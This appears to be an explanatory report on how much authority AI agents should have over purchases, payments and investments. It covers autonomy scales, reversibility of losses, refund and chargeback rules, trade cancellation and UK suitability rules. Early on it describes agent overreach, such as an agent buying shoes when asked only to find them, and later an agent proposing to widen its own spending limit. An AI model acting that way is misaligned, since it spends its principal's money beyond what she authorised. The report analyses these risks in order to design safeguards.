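# Graded autonomy for AI agents that buy, pay and invest

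## What does it mean to give an AI agent graded authority over money?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans steps and uses tools to pursue a goal for someone. The tools connect the model to the outside world, such as a web browser, a shop's checkout, a bank's payment interface or a broker's order screen. With these, an agent can find and pay for a product, move savings between accounts or trade funds. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics for anyone who gets somebody else to act for them.

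An AI agent's authority over money is rarely all or nothing. A principal can let the agent look things up, make suggestions, prepare a payment and wait for approval, or pay without asking within agreed limits. The agent's autonomy level is how far it may go without its principal. A mandate is the recorded grant of authority behind that level, stating what the agent may do, within what limits and until when. For example, "One pair of running shoes, size 7, at most £65 with delivery, by Friday" is a mandate. "Sort out my shoes" barely qualifies, because the agent has to guess the price, the deadline and whether to buy anything at all.

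How much authority an agent should have depends heavily on the decision. An agent might be asked to buy a £60 pair of shoes that can be returned, book a £600 hotel stay with no refund, move £6,000 of savings from one broad fund to another to restore the intended mix, or make a £60,000 pension transfer that gives up guaranteed benefits. The same agent running on the same model could plausibly complete the steps for all four, but the principal can infer very little from that about which ones it should do alone.

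### Ability, permission and wish

People who call agents "autonomous" often conflate what an agent can do, what its credentials permit, and what its principal would want it to do without being asked.

Testing shows an agent's ability, such as whether it finds the right shoe, reads the size chart correctly and completes the checkout. Its permission is whatever its credentials allow. If a shopper stores a credit card with £5,000 of unused credit in the browser that the agent drives, the agent can spend £5,000, whatever the shopper intended. The shopper would usually want it to do much less than that without being asked, and those limits are mostly unwritten.

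Many problems arise when an agent's credentials permit something different from what its principal wants. Suppose a shopper types "find me some running shoes" and the agent buys a pair. The card is valid, the purchase looks ordinary to the bank, and no technical limit stops it. This is still overreach, which means that the agent went further without confirmation than its principal would allow. The opposite mismatch can occur when a shopper would happily let the agent reorder the same pair every spring but the bank requires a passcode each time.

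*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability and from what it calls agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. An agent that must ask before every step has very little autonomy, even if a browser, a card and a brokerage login give it plenty of agency. A developer can therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its model or tools.

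A level in their scheme fixes roughly when the agent stops to ask, but it is harder to make the agent stop where a particular shopper would want it to. Feng and colleagues list a version of this problem as open: an agent told to seek approval before consequential actions may not be able to tell which actions are consequential. Money helps a little, because software can detect a payment. But accepting a retailer's terms or cancelling an earlier order can matter as much as paying, and may not show up as a payment.

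### Five roles for the human

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who does the planning while the agent helps on demand, for example by summarising a page or suggesting a search. A *collaborator* and the agent can both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the plan directly or take over the agent's part at any moment. When the user is a *consultant*, the agent takes the lead, drawing up the plan and working through it over a longer stretch while asking for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over.

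The agent contacts an *approver* only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off, and the approver can list those actions beforehand. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they worry that disengaged users will approve things without reading them. At the highest level of autonomy, the user is an *observer*, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise influence what the agent does.

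They propose autonomy certificates so that outsiders can rely on these labels. A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it operates with a given model, set of tools and environment. If any of those changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. The proposed test starts with no human help and adds more each round until the agent reaches a set success threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent can fail the unaided round because it cannot do the task, or because its developers built it to stop and wait for approval, which is an intended safeguard in a payment agent. The test treats these two cases alike, although the rest of their argument separates them.

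The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could affect retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, adopts the five-role scale and gives a financial example for each role, from an agent that summarises product terms for an operator to one that prepares a transfer for an approver. Mills uses the scale to show how benefits and risks change as the human becomes less involved. He expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous.

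Mills defines the top level of autonomy differently from the original. In the original, the observer can only watch the agent or shut it off, whereas Mills's observer sets boundaries in advance and the agent acts continuously within them. Someone who sets a £65 ceiling and a Friday deadline gives the agent more direction than someone who states a goal and has only an off-switch. The FCA has not yet decided how such delegation should work. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reported in October that the regulator is building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work and plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

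### Four levels for money

When an agent handles money, what matters most is the moment when the money is committed. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) makes that moment easier to identify by sorting financial tasks into four levels of agent authority: *assist*, *recommend*, *act with approval* and *act within limits*. Han's trading agent retrieves market data at the first level, proposes trades at the second, submits orders that someone has approved at the third, and executes and adapts by itself at the fourth. The same model may be used at every level, but higher levels require more evidence to show afterwards how a decision was made. Most of the paper is about that evidence.

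*Act within limits* is narrower than Han's top level, "act autonomously". An agent acting within limits needs no approval for actions its mandate covers, but it must ask before taking any other.

| Level | Han's example from wealth management | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues | Mills's nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Surface information | Operator | Summarises product terms |
| Recommend | Recommend an allocation | Collaborator or consultant, if the agent stops short of committing money | Compares savings products; builds a switching plan |
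| Act with approval | Execute an approved rebalance | Approver, with every payment or trade on the approval list | Prepares an application or transfer for approval |
| Act within limits | Rebalance autonomously | Approver, with only the exceptions on the approval list | Executes approved actions and logs them for review |

Not all the roles match the four levels exactly. The approver role can fall under two levels, depending on which payments the user lists as needing approval. If the user lists every payment, the agent acts with approval. If the user lists only payments above £65, the agent acts within limits for the rest. An observer who can only switch the agent off has no counterpart in the four levels, because that agent has no mandate to stay within.

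Other scales define their levels differently, so a level number is close to useless unless one knows which scale it comes from. In *SoK*, a review of security problems in commerce by agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use four levels, numbered 0 to 3: advisory, supervised, delegated and fully autonomous. Their Level 1 agent already executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, with people stepping in for exceptions, whereas Level 1 for Feng and colleagues is an agent that waits for someone to invoke it.

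Mao and colleagues also reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for a system that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions without needing approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and payment networks. This definition excludes chatbots that only advise, tools that wait for human confirmation, and older trading programs that follow fixed rules. Nothing below *act within limits* qualifies, and many of the systems that firms report as agents would not qualify either.

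### One pair of shoes, four ways

Suppose a runner needs new shoes and has about £60 to spend.

At the *assist* level, she does the shopping herself. She might ask the agent to explain "heel drop" or to find the return terms in a retailer's small print, but she chooses the pair and pays for it. She also does the checking, including whether the agent got the return terms right.

At the *recommend* level, the agent searches and returns three ranked pairs, with reasons. She picks one and types in her own card details, so the decision to spend is still entirely hers. But the agent influences her choice more than it seems, because she never sees the hundreds of pairs it discarded. She needs to check whether the ranking reflects her feet and her budget or, say, a retailer's payment for a good position.

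At *act with approval* the agent picks the pair, fills the basket, enters her size and address, and stops at the payment button. A screen shows her the shoe, the retailer and the total. She taps yes and the agent places the order. The agent chooses the shoes, but she decides whether to buy them before any money moves. She can check only what the screen shows, so if it leaves out an £8 charge for returns, she approves the purchase without knowing about it.

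At *act within limits* she grants the mandate on Monday (size 7, at most £65 with delivery, free returns, by Friday). On Wednesday a pair drops to £58 and the agent buys it, so the agent both chooses and commits. Software checks the order against the mandate before payment, and she checks it afterwards, when the receipt or the parcel arrives. Her judgement went into writing the mandate, so the software can't enforce a condition she forgot to include, such as "not white". Mills describes this kind of consent as more continuous and conditional than a yes to each separate step.

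Alipay, the Chinese payment app that belongs to Ant Group, has announced services much like this last one. The journalist 李 (2026) describes three of them in *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单*: an agent that orders goods at fixed intervals, one that buys when the price falls below the user's target, and one that buys when an item goes on sale or comes back into stock. Ant's trust system pays if it can verify the agent and the purchase is within the agent's authority. If there is doubt, it checks with the user, and if the agent has plainly exceeded its authority, it refuses the payment.

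Alipay also plans a separate wallet agent, as TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026) confirms. In 李's example, a shopping assistant works out which coffee to order, and the wallet agent checks that the order matches what the user asked for and authorised before it releases the payment. Even a service built for the top level requires approval for some purchases and blocks others outright, so it makes more sense to assign a level to each kind of action than to the agent as a whole.

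### From a yes to a settled transaction

Paying by card involves several steps. When the agent submits the runner's card details, the retailer's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the card, the available funds and any signs of fraud, then approves or declines the request. This step, called authorisation, normally sets the £58 aside without moving it. The retailer claims the money later, often when it dispatches the shoes. The network works out what the banks owe one another, and the issuing bank pays the retailer's bank, typically within a few days. This is settlement, the point at which money or securities have finally changed hands.

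For a share order, the investor or the agent instead sends a broker the quantity and perhaps a price limit, and the broker routes the order to an exchange or a dealer. When a counterparty takes the other side, the trade executes and both sides are bound at that price. Clearing then establishes who owes what to whom, and the shares and cash change hands two business days after the trade in the UK and one in the United States. Many funds like those in the £6,000 rebalancing trade do not trade on an exchange. The fund's manager fills orders at the next valuation, so the agent commits before anyone knows the exact price.

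In both cases the principal is bound before settlement, sometimes days before. An approval prompt has to come before the principal is bound, because one that appears after the retailer has accepted the order or the trade has executed only notifies the principal.

### How far deployment has gone

Financial firms have taken up agents quickly and given them very little authority over money. The best UK evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth joint survey with the FCA. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. A further 14% plan to deploy them within a year, as Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports, but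 only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. If the base is the same 105 firms, that is about two of them. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expect agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

Most of these agents therefore assist or recommend on the four-level scale. The results describe the firms that responded and may not hold for the whole sector. They also heavily reflect large firms, as the top ten respondents account for 43% of all the AI systems reported.

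Some other figures are much higher. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, which found that 62% of financial firms have agents and that 93% of those firms give the agents autonomy. These figures can hardly measure the same thing as the UK's 2%. The Alliance's definition of autonomy probably includes any step an agent performs without a prompt, while the British figure requires *broad* autonomy, and the samples also differ. Worldwide, Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% have moved beyond the pilot stage.

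Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to 香港01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 30% already use agents and 25% are running pilots, including for some trading-related work. In effect, the regulator wants graded authority, with controls in proportion to a system's permissions and possible impact, and does not ask for human approval of every action.

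Consumer payments by agents are harder to measure. Alipay told 李 that purchase tasks handled by agents had grown sevenfold in five months and that monthly payments per user had grown threefold. These are the company's own figures, and growth rates don't show the scale of payments without a starting point. A more cautious estimate comes from Gary Liu, who runs the merchant payments business of Ant International, in the same group as Alipay. He told The Business Times' *人工智能在支付领域的价值何在？* that more than 90% of AI applications in payments improve tasks that merchants already perform, such as contesting disputed charges. Agents that handle a shopper's whole task, including checkout, make up a much smaller share, though he expects it to grow significantly. His figure counts uses of AI, so it does not measure the share of purchases that agents complete.

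In August, Yicai Global's *Ant CEO Predicts ‘Explosive Growth’ in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Ant Group's chief executive predicted "explosive growth" in commerce by agents within six to twelve months. In September, according to 聯合新聞網's *從KYC到「KYA」！AI支付進入場景落地比拼時期* (2026), he said that the industry had done relatively little on authorisation, identity and the evaluation of agents, and that winning users' trust would take time. Mills's consumer research also suggests that trust is limited, with one in five UK adults open to letting AI make decisions for them.

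## How much can be lost, and can it be undone?

Most spending limits treat the size of a payment as a measure of its risk. Size is a reasonable place to start, but if an agent gets two £600 payments wrong, one may come back in full and the other not at all. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, compares a $4,000 hotel booking that the guest can cancel for free until Thursday with a $4 automated reply that confirms availability to the wrong vendor. The guest can get the $4,000 back, but nobody can take back the message. TinyFish concludes that you can tell almost nothing about reversibility from the dollar figure. That is fair, but the price still puts a rough ceiling on the loss from most bad purchases.

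### What makes a loss large

A £600 loss that only annoys one household can make another miss a rent payment. Economists often assume that people value money roughly in proportion to its logarithm, so the harm depends on the fraction of their wealth they lose. On that assumption, losing £600 from savings of £800 hurts about 180 times as much as losing £600 from savings of £80,000. The exact multiple depends on the formula and shouldn't be given much weight, but a developer who sets the same £600 limit for every user clearly doesn't protect them equally.

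Small losses also add up. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, an essay on the Fintech POV newsletter, describes an agent that pays other services tiny sums for data. If one of them returns an out-of-date price, the agent can't detect the error because it doesn't already have the correct price, so it pays again. At 2p a request and 1,000 requests a day, the agent would waste £600 in a month, though no single payment would look odd.

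According to the essay, budgeting for agents' errors the way firms already budget for fraud works best when the errors are independent, and an agent's errors often aren't. If an agent makes 1,000 payments of £1, each with a 1% chance of going to the wrong place, the expected loss is £10. If the errors are independent, the total loss will almost never exceed £25. If they all depend on whether one address in the agent's records is correct, the expected loss is still £10, but there is a 1% chance of losing the whole £1,000.

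The potential loss from a subscription is harder to estimate because nobody knows at the start how long it will last. An agent that accepts a free trial spends nothing that day, so a £65 limit on each purchase won't stop it. If the trial turns into £12 a month and nobody notices for two years, it will have cost £288. A better measure of the stake is the monthly price multiplied by the number of months likely to pass before the principal notices and can cancel, including any minimum term.

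An agent with permission to borrow can lose more than the money it was given to invest. Suppose it buys £5,000 of shares with £1,000 of its principal's money and £4,000 borrowed from the broker. A 20% fall in the shares would wipe out the £1,000. A 30% fall would lose £1,500, leaving the principal £500 in debt to the broker. Some retail products cap losses at the money in the account, but an ordinary loan from a broker does not.

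### What stays lost

The *unrecoverable loss* is what remains lost after every available refund, cancellation or opposite trade. As a formula,

U = L − R,

where L is the loss before anyone tries to recover it and R is what the principal gets back, net of the cost of getting it. If the £60 shoes are useless to the runner and she sends them back for a full refund, paying £5 for postage, then L is £60, R is £55 and U is £5.

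R also depends on when she notices. The *reversal window* is the time during which an action can still be undone, and once it closes she can no longer get a refund. Suppose she has a 90% chance of noticing in time and a 10% chance of being left with a useless pair. Her expected unrecoverable loss is 0.9 × £5 + 0.1 × £60, or £10.50, of which £6 comes from the chance that she misses the deadline. A reminder that raised her chance of noticing to 95% would save her £2.75 on average, slightly more than halving the postage would.

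Computer scientists have started to sort agents' actions by how far they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a web page, change nothing outside the agent. *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further step leads to an acceptable result, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. *Irreversible* actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much.

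There is a proof that no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful in practice. A cleverer agent can't get a cancellation fee back, but better tools can help, and so can a plan that leaves the irreversible step until last.

Their *reversibility ratio* is the share of the tools available for a task that are either idempotent or reversible. It is less helpful for money because it doesn't account for how much each tool could lose. An agent with nine search tools and one tool that transfers a pension scores 0.9, which makes the task sound safe.

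*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Hardly any payment passes, because the money is in someone else's account and that person or their bank has to cooperate. A payment is at best compensable, which the paper defines as meaning that an acceptable equivalent can be reached at a bounded cost that can be known in advance. Returning the shoes for £5 meets that definition, but reversing the £6,000 rebalancing trade doesn't, because nobody knows in advance what the funds will cost on the day the investor discovers the mistake.

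Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on files, databases and browsers rather than payments, but one of their results probably applies to payments too. Every time they restored a saved copy of a file that had since been edited, the edit was lost. Suppose an agent moves £6,000 from savings to a current account by mistake, and £900 of rent then leaves the current account. Sending back the whole £6,000 would restore the savings balance but could leave the current account overdrawn.

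A developer who grants authority according to a tool's reversibility label should also expect many of the labels to be arguable. Sufi reviewed 148 software tools and agreed with the draft label for only 75 of them. He rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft had. This was one co-author's review, and AI proposed most of the ratings, so it doesn't establish which labels were right.

### Returns and the right to cancel

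UK law lets consumers cancel most online and other distance purchases of goods, without giving a reason, until 14 days after the day the goods arrive. They must then send the goods back within 14 days of telling the retailer, and they usually pay for the return. The retailer must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, normally within 14 days of getting the goods back or seeing proof that the consumer has posted them. If the retailer never told the consumer about the right to cancel, the cancellation period can last up to 12 months longer.

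The return period starts when the goods arrive, which helps a shopper who uses an agent. The runner may not know on Wednesday that the agent has bought anything, but she will notice a parcel on Friday. She can try the shoes on indoors, as she could in a shop. If she goes for a run in them, the retailer can deduct the lost value from her refund. Many retailers' own policies offer longer periods or free returns, so an agent has to check the terms shop by shop.

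The right excludes personalised goods, food that spoils quickly and accommodation booked for specific dates. Whether the £600 hotel stay can be refunded therefore depends entirely on the rate the agent picks. 박정인 (2026), in *AI가 결제하는 시대, 소비자는 무엇을 통제할 수 있어야 하나*, gives the example of a guest who asks for a fully refundable room for at most 300,000 won. The agent books one for 250,000 won, which is within the budget but non-refundable.

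An agent can weigh the extra price of a refundable rate against the chance of cancelling. If a room costs £600 without refunds and £660 with free cancellation, the two rates have the same expected cost when the chance of cancelling is about 9% (60 divided by 660). Above that, the refundable rate is cheaper on average. An agent that sorts only by price will choose the £600 rate even for a guest who has said her dates might change.

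The window for cancelling travel can also depend on where the agent buys. TinyFish points out that US rules give passengers who book directly with an airline 24 hours to cancel without penalty if departure is more than a week away. The UK's 14-day right to cancel doesn't cover passenger transport. An agent that has learned one country's or seller's rule can easily assume a right that its principal doesn't have.

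For investing, the most important exclusion from UK consumers' 14-day right to cancel covers goods or services whose price depends on financial market fluctuations that the trader can't control. The same law leaves financial services contracts to other rules. If investors could return a fund within 14 days at the price they had paid, they would keep it when it rose and return it when it fell, and the seller would bear every loss. This is rarely a problem for goods such as shoes, because their prices don't usually change enough in two weeks.

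The UK's rules on unfair contract terms make a similar exception. Their schedule of *Consumer contract terms which may be regarded as unfair* includes terms that let a trader set the price after the consumer is bound, but that entry doesn't apply to securities or to other products whose price follows a market the trader doesn't control. An investor in a fund that sets its price once a day accepts this kind of term with every order.

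### Chargebacks and bank transfers

A chargeback is the return of a card payment through the card network after a dispute. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, which files a dispute under one of the network's listed reasons. The retailer can accept it or send evidence against it. Visa and Mastercard typically allow about 120 days to file a dispute, though the starting date varies with the reason. The money can come back long after settlement, but the process takes time and the cardholder may lose.

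The listed reasons mostly concern problems with the sale, such as goods that never arrived or did not match their description. US credit card law similarly lets consumers dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Neither route is meant for a buyer who received what the agent ordered but would have preferred something else. TinyFish notes that Visa's public list still has no reason covering a good product that the agent chose badly, even though Visa's April 2026 rules require agents' purchases to follow the cardholder's criteria.

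That leaves a gap for the kind of mistake agents are especially likely to make. If the agent orders trail shoes for someone who runs on roads, and they arrive on time in the right size, the retailer has done nothing wrong. The runner still has a right to return them. For the hotel, she has no right to cancel and usually no grounds for a chargeback.

American Express is an exception, as it has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes it as currently the only credit card provider with such protection. Other banks are becoming less generous. Chase has warned customers that authorised transactions might not be reversible, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For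 AI Mistakes* (2026). Legal liability is a separate question, but a shopper who assumes she can recover her money through her card after an agent chooses badly is probably wrong.

Bank transfers are harder to reverse than card payments. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money (a recall), but once the money has reached the recipient's account, which may take only seconds with an instant transfer, the recipient usually has to agree. There may be no firm deadline for requesting a recall, but the chance of recovering the money falls quickly because the recipient may spend it or move it elsewhere. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* places wires, which are bank transfers typically used for larger sums, between card payments and most cryptocurrency transfers in how easily they can be reversed.

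Finality also protects sellers, who can hand over a car or a house without worrying that the payment will later be reversed. Settlement finality laws protect completed transfers for much the same reason, so that one bank's failure doesn't undo payments that other banks have already relied on. Someone who has paid by mistake may still have a legal claim to the money, but enforcing it means getting a new payment from the recipient.

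Cryptocurrency transfers usually have no bank or card network that can order a return. The essay gives an example with USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one US dollar, which exists on several blockchains. An agent looks up the right address for a worker but sends the tokens on the wrong blockchain, where the worker can't reach them. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list and a trial run correctly shows that the transfer will succeed, but the worker doesn't get paid. A small test transfer that the worker confirms before the full payment would probably have caught the mistake. It would have cost a few pence and delayed the payment.

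Zhai and colleagues and *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, both give a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible action. That seems too simple. A card payment settles within days but can be reversed months later through a chargeback. A share purchase becomes hard to undo at its original price within minutes, but settles a day or two later. An agent's developer therefore can't treat settlement as the end of the reversal window.

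### Undoing a trade

Stock exchanges can cancel trades, but their rules rarely help an investor whose agent has made a bad choice. Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* requires a member firm to complain within 30 minutes of the trade, so a private investor has to notice the mistake and persuade her broker to act in that time. Even then, Nasdaq generally won't review trades made during normal market hours, because a separate mechanism already blocks trades in most US shares at prices outside a band around the recent price. Nasdaq makes exceptions for cases such as a failure of that mechanism.

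When Nasdaq does review a trade, it mostly looks at the price. Before the market opens, for example, the threshold for a share that last traded at $40 is 10%, so a purchase at $44 or more may qualify for cancellation, but one at $43.50 normally stands. If an agent mistakenly buys 600 shares instead of 60 at the going price, the investor keeps all 600 because the price is within the threshold.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, applies similar thresholds to trades in listed shares that take place away from an exchange. Its rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, also covers the unusual case in which wrong information about a share issue distorts its price, sometimes for several days. In that case, FINRA can cancel the whole series of trades, except those that have reached their settlement date.

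Under its *Error Trades and Erroneous Order Submission Policy*, the London Metal Exchange (LME) publishes a range of prices around a reference price and refuses requests to cancel error trades within that range. Exchanges can also cancel trades that one side wants to keep. FX Markets' *Clearing members combing rule books after LME lawsuit win* reports that the LME did this with nickel trades and won the resulting lawsuit, largely because its published rules gave it the power. An exchange can therefore cancel an agent's successful trade without any involvement from the agent or its principal.

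To undo an ordinary mistake, the investor has to make the opposite trade. Suppose she holds 1,200 units of Fund A at £5 each, and her agent wrongly sells them to buy £6,000 of Fund B. If both funds trade on an exchange, she can swap back the same day for perhaps £12 in trading costs. If she notices only when Fund A has risen to £5.50 and Fund B hasn't moved, buying back 1,200 units costs £6,600, which is £600 more than her Fund B holding is worth.

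Her loss is

V × (a − b) + c,

where V is the sum traded, a is the return on the fund she sold, b is the return on the fund she bought and c is the cost of trading. If both funds rise by 10%, the price terms cancel and she loses only the trading costs. If Fund A falls by 10% while Fund B stays flat, the agent's mistake has made her about £600 better off. This is one reason why bad trades are hard to spot from results alone.

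Delay makes a large loss more likely. Suppose the gap between the two funds typically moves by 10% over a year. On the standard assumption that typical price moves grow with the square root of time, the typical gain or loss is about £38 after a day, £173 after a month and £600 after a year. The investor can make the opposite trade at any time, so she has no deadline like the runner's, but the price keeps moving while she waits.

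### The four cases compared

The table assumes that each action turns out to be a mistake and counts only direct money losses. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Way to undo it | Unrecoverable loss if noticed early | Unrecoverable loss if noticed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 shoes | Return them for a refund | £5 postage | £60, less any resale value |
| £600 non-refundable hotel stay | None after booking | £600 | £600 |
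| £6,000 rebalancing trade | Make the opposite trade | £12 on the same day | £600 after a 10% adverse move, plus trading costs |
| £60,000 pension transfer | Withdraw before the old scheme pays out | Little or nothing | £12,000 of lost guarantees |

For the pension, the £12,000 is the extra cost of replacing the guaranteed income the saver gave up. She receives £60,000, but the same income would cost £72,000 to buy elsewhere. Her new provider may give her a cooling-off period, but the old scheme doesn't have to take her back if she cancels. She could still have most of her £60,000 but be unable to restore the guarantee at its old price.

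An investment can be easier to undo than a purchase, although people often assume that purchases are low-stakes and reversible and that investments are neither. The rebalancing trade involves ten times as much money as the hotel booking, yet undoing it the same day costs £12, while cancelling the hotel a minute after booking costs the full £600. Even if the market moved 10% against the trade, undoing it would cost only about as much as cancelling the hotel. A limit based on the amount alone would allow the hotel and stop the trade.

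The assumption is still partly right. Of the four, only the shoes come with a legal right to a refund at the original price, and the pension accounts for by far the largest loss. Investment losses can also keep growing after the mistake, and with borrowed money they can exceed the amount invested. But "purchase" and "investment" are poor labels for deciding what an agent may do, because the hotel's refund terms and the day the investor notices the trade matter more.

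Mills expects financial firms to automate more of their routine, easily reversed tasks and to put stronger controls on high-value actions. The rebalancing trade could fall into either group, because it is routine and cheap to reverse for a few hours, but £6,000 is a lot of money to most savers. Messaging the investor that afternoon would probably keep the cost of a mistake near £12. The same message about the hotel or a completed pension transfer would come too late to prevent any of the loss.

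## What must an agent know before it buys or invests?

Some losses happen only because the agent lacked a fact its principal could have supplied, for example that her travel dates might change or that she will need her savings next year. Mills sorts the data a financial agent needs into three kinds, which also apply to shopping. *Goal data* covers what the agent is trying to achieve, why and for whom. *Observation data* is what it can find out about prices, products, the other party and the principal's finances. *Outcome data* records what the agent did, what resulted and whether it met the goal.

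| Kind of data | £60 shoes | £6,000 rebalancing trade |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Road shoes, size 7, at most £65 with delivery, by Friday | The intended mix, what the money is for, when she will need it, how large a fall she would accept |
| Observation | Stock, full price, seller, product details, return terms | Fund prices and charges, her other accounts, income, debts and tax position |
| Outcome | Whether the shoes arrive and fit | Whether the trade restored the mix and, much later, whether the strategy was any good |

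### What a purchase requires

The agent has to know what the runner needs the shoes for, because "running shoes" covers both road and trail pairs. It also needs the return terms and a price ceiling that includes delivery and any charge for returns. Finally, it has to know who the seller is, which isn't always obvious on a marketplace where one company runs the site and another takes the order.

The product details have to match the need exactly. A UK size 7 is roughly a US 8 in men's shoes and a US 9 in women's, so an agent that needs a UK 7 and chooses "7" on an American site may order the wrong pair. If the buyer has wide feet, a review that calls the shoe comfortable doesn't show that it will fit, but a width measurement might. A *warrant* is evidence about a product that is enough to settle the buyer's stated concern.

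The agent can do all this without knowing what she earns, because she has already reduced her budget to one number, £65. A single number works less well for bigger purchases, such as the £600 hotel stay, because the agent may not know that her rent is due on Monday.

### What an investment requires

To make the £6,000 rebalancing trade, the agent needs much more than a price ceiling. It has to know what the investor is saving for, such as a house deposit or retirement, and how long she can keep the money invested. It needs to know her income and regular bills, because someone with little to spare each month may have to sell at a bad time. It also needs to know her debts, which could rule out investing altogether. If she puts £3,000 into a fund that returns 5% a year, she earns £150, but owing the same sum on a credit card at 25% costs her about £750 a year in interest.

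Tax can matter more than trading costs. Suppose the holding she sells has gained £2,000. If she pays higher-rate tax in the UK and has used up her annual allowance for gains, she owes £480, or nothing if the holding is in an individual savings account (ISA). The agent also needs to know what else she owns, how well she understands the risks, and her capacity for loss, which is how much she could lose without giving up something she needs.

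### How suitability works

Regulators already require financial firms to collect most of this information. *Suitability* is the requirement that an investment recommendation or decision fit the client's aims, finances, knowledge and tolerance for loss. The EU's version, in its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), covers both advice and portfolio management. Portfolio management is often called *discretionary management*, because the manager trades for a client without approval of each trade. A discretionary manager is therefore the nearest human equivalent of an agent that acts within limits.

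The UK kept these requirements after it left the EU. They now sit in the FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*, part of its conduct rules for firms. For the £6,000 trade, a firm would work through them roughly like this:

1. The firm decides how much it needs to know, given the service it provides.
2. It obtains the essential facts. These include the investments the client knows and how often she has traded them, her education and job, her income, assets and regular commitments, and the purpose and length of the investment.
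3. It takes reasonable steps to check that the facts are reliable. Its questions must be ones she is likely to understand, and it has to look for obvious inaccuracies in her answers.
4. It tests the specific trade. The trade must meet her objectives and risk tolerance, she must be able to bear the risk financially, and she must have enough knowledge to understand the risks of the trade or of the way the firm manages her portfolio.
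5. Because the trade replaces one fund with another, the firm compares the costs and benefits. It must be reasonably able to demonstrate that the benefits are greater.
6. If nothing it offers is suitable, it must not recommend anything or trade.

As well as applying these tests to each trade, an agent needs to check how often it trades. Under the FCA's guidance, a series of trades can be unsuitable because there are too many of them, even if each looks suitable on its own. An agent that rebalanced every working day at £12 a time would spend about £3,000 a year, mostly to correct tiny drifts.

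Under the same chapter, if a manager suggests that the client change the mandate, the firm has to treat the suggestion as a recommendation and assess its suitability. So if a firm's investment agent proposes raising its own limit from £6,000 to £10,000, the firm has to establish that the wider mandate suits the client before acting on her "yes".

An AI agent's expertise probably doesn't count as the client's either. When one person represents another, the firm assesses the client's finances and aims, but it assesses the representative's knowledge instead of the client's. That rule refers to "natural persons" (human beings). On that wording, an investor who doesn't understand a product can't pass the knowledge test by relying on her agent's understanding.

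All of these duties fall on firms that advise investors or manage their money. If an investor's own general-purpose agent sends an order directly to a broker, there may be no suitability check.

### When information is missing or out of date

A firm must not make a recommendation if it doesn't obtain the required information. This prohibition is in both the FCA's rules and the *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness* section of the detailed regulation under MiFID II. The FCA's *COBS 9.2 Assessing suitability*, which covers business outside MiFID, also bars a manager from trading without the necessary information.

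Professional Paraplanner's *FCA's changing view of suitability* describes how the regulator grades advice files. A file can fail because the advice was unsuitable or because it has a "material information gap", which means the firm never collected what it needed to judge suitability. Such a file can fail even if the advice was good.

Under the FCA's guidance, the client can still ask the firm to arrange the deal without advice, and the firm should then get her instructions in writing. Missing information therefore limits the service the firm can give but doesn't necessarily stop the trade. A developer could build an agent the same way, so that when data is missing, it prepares an order for the investor to decide on instead of acting within limits.

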